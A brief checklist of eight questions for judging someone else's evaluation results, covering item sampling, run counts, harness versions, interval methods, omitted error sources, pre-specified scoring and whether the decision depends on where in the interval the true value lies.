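### A checklist for judging someone else's evaluation

A reader short of time can start with the last question, because missing details matter less when the decision would be the same at both ends of the interval, unless an omitted error could be larger than the interval.

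1. Does the number describe these particular items, similar items, or the tasks that you care about?
2. How many independent items and how many runs per item did the evaluator use, and is the standard error plausible for those numbers?
3. Which version of the system, harness, tools and budget did the evaluator use, and did a second harness give a similar result?
4. Does the interval cover the choice of items, the variation between runs, or both, and does the report name the method?
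5. Which errors does the interval leave out, such as prompt wording, grader bias, faulty items or copied answers, and how large could they be?
6. Did the evaluator choose the prompts, scoring rule and measurement model before seeing the final results, and what did the reasonable alternatives give?
7. Do the conclusions go beyond the tasks and conditions in the test?
8. Would your decision change between one end of the interval and the other, and which mistake would cost more?
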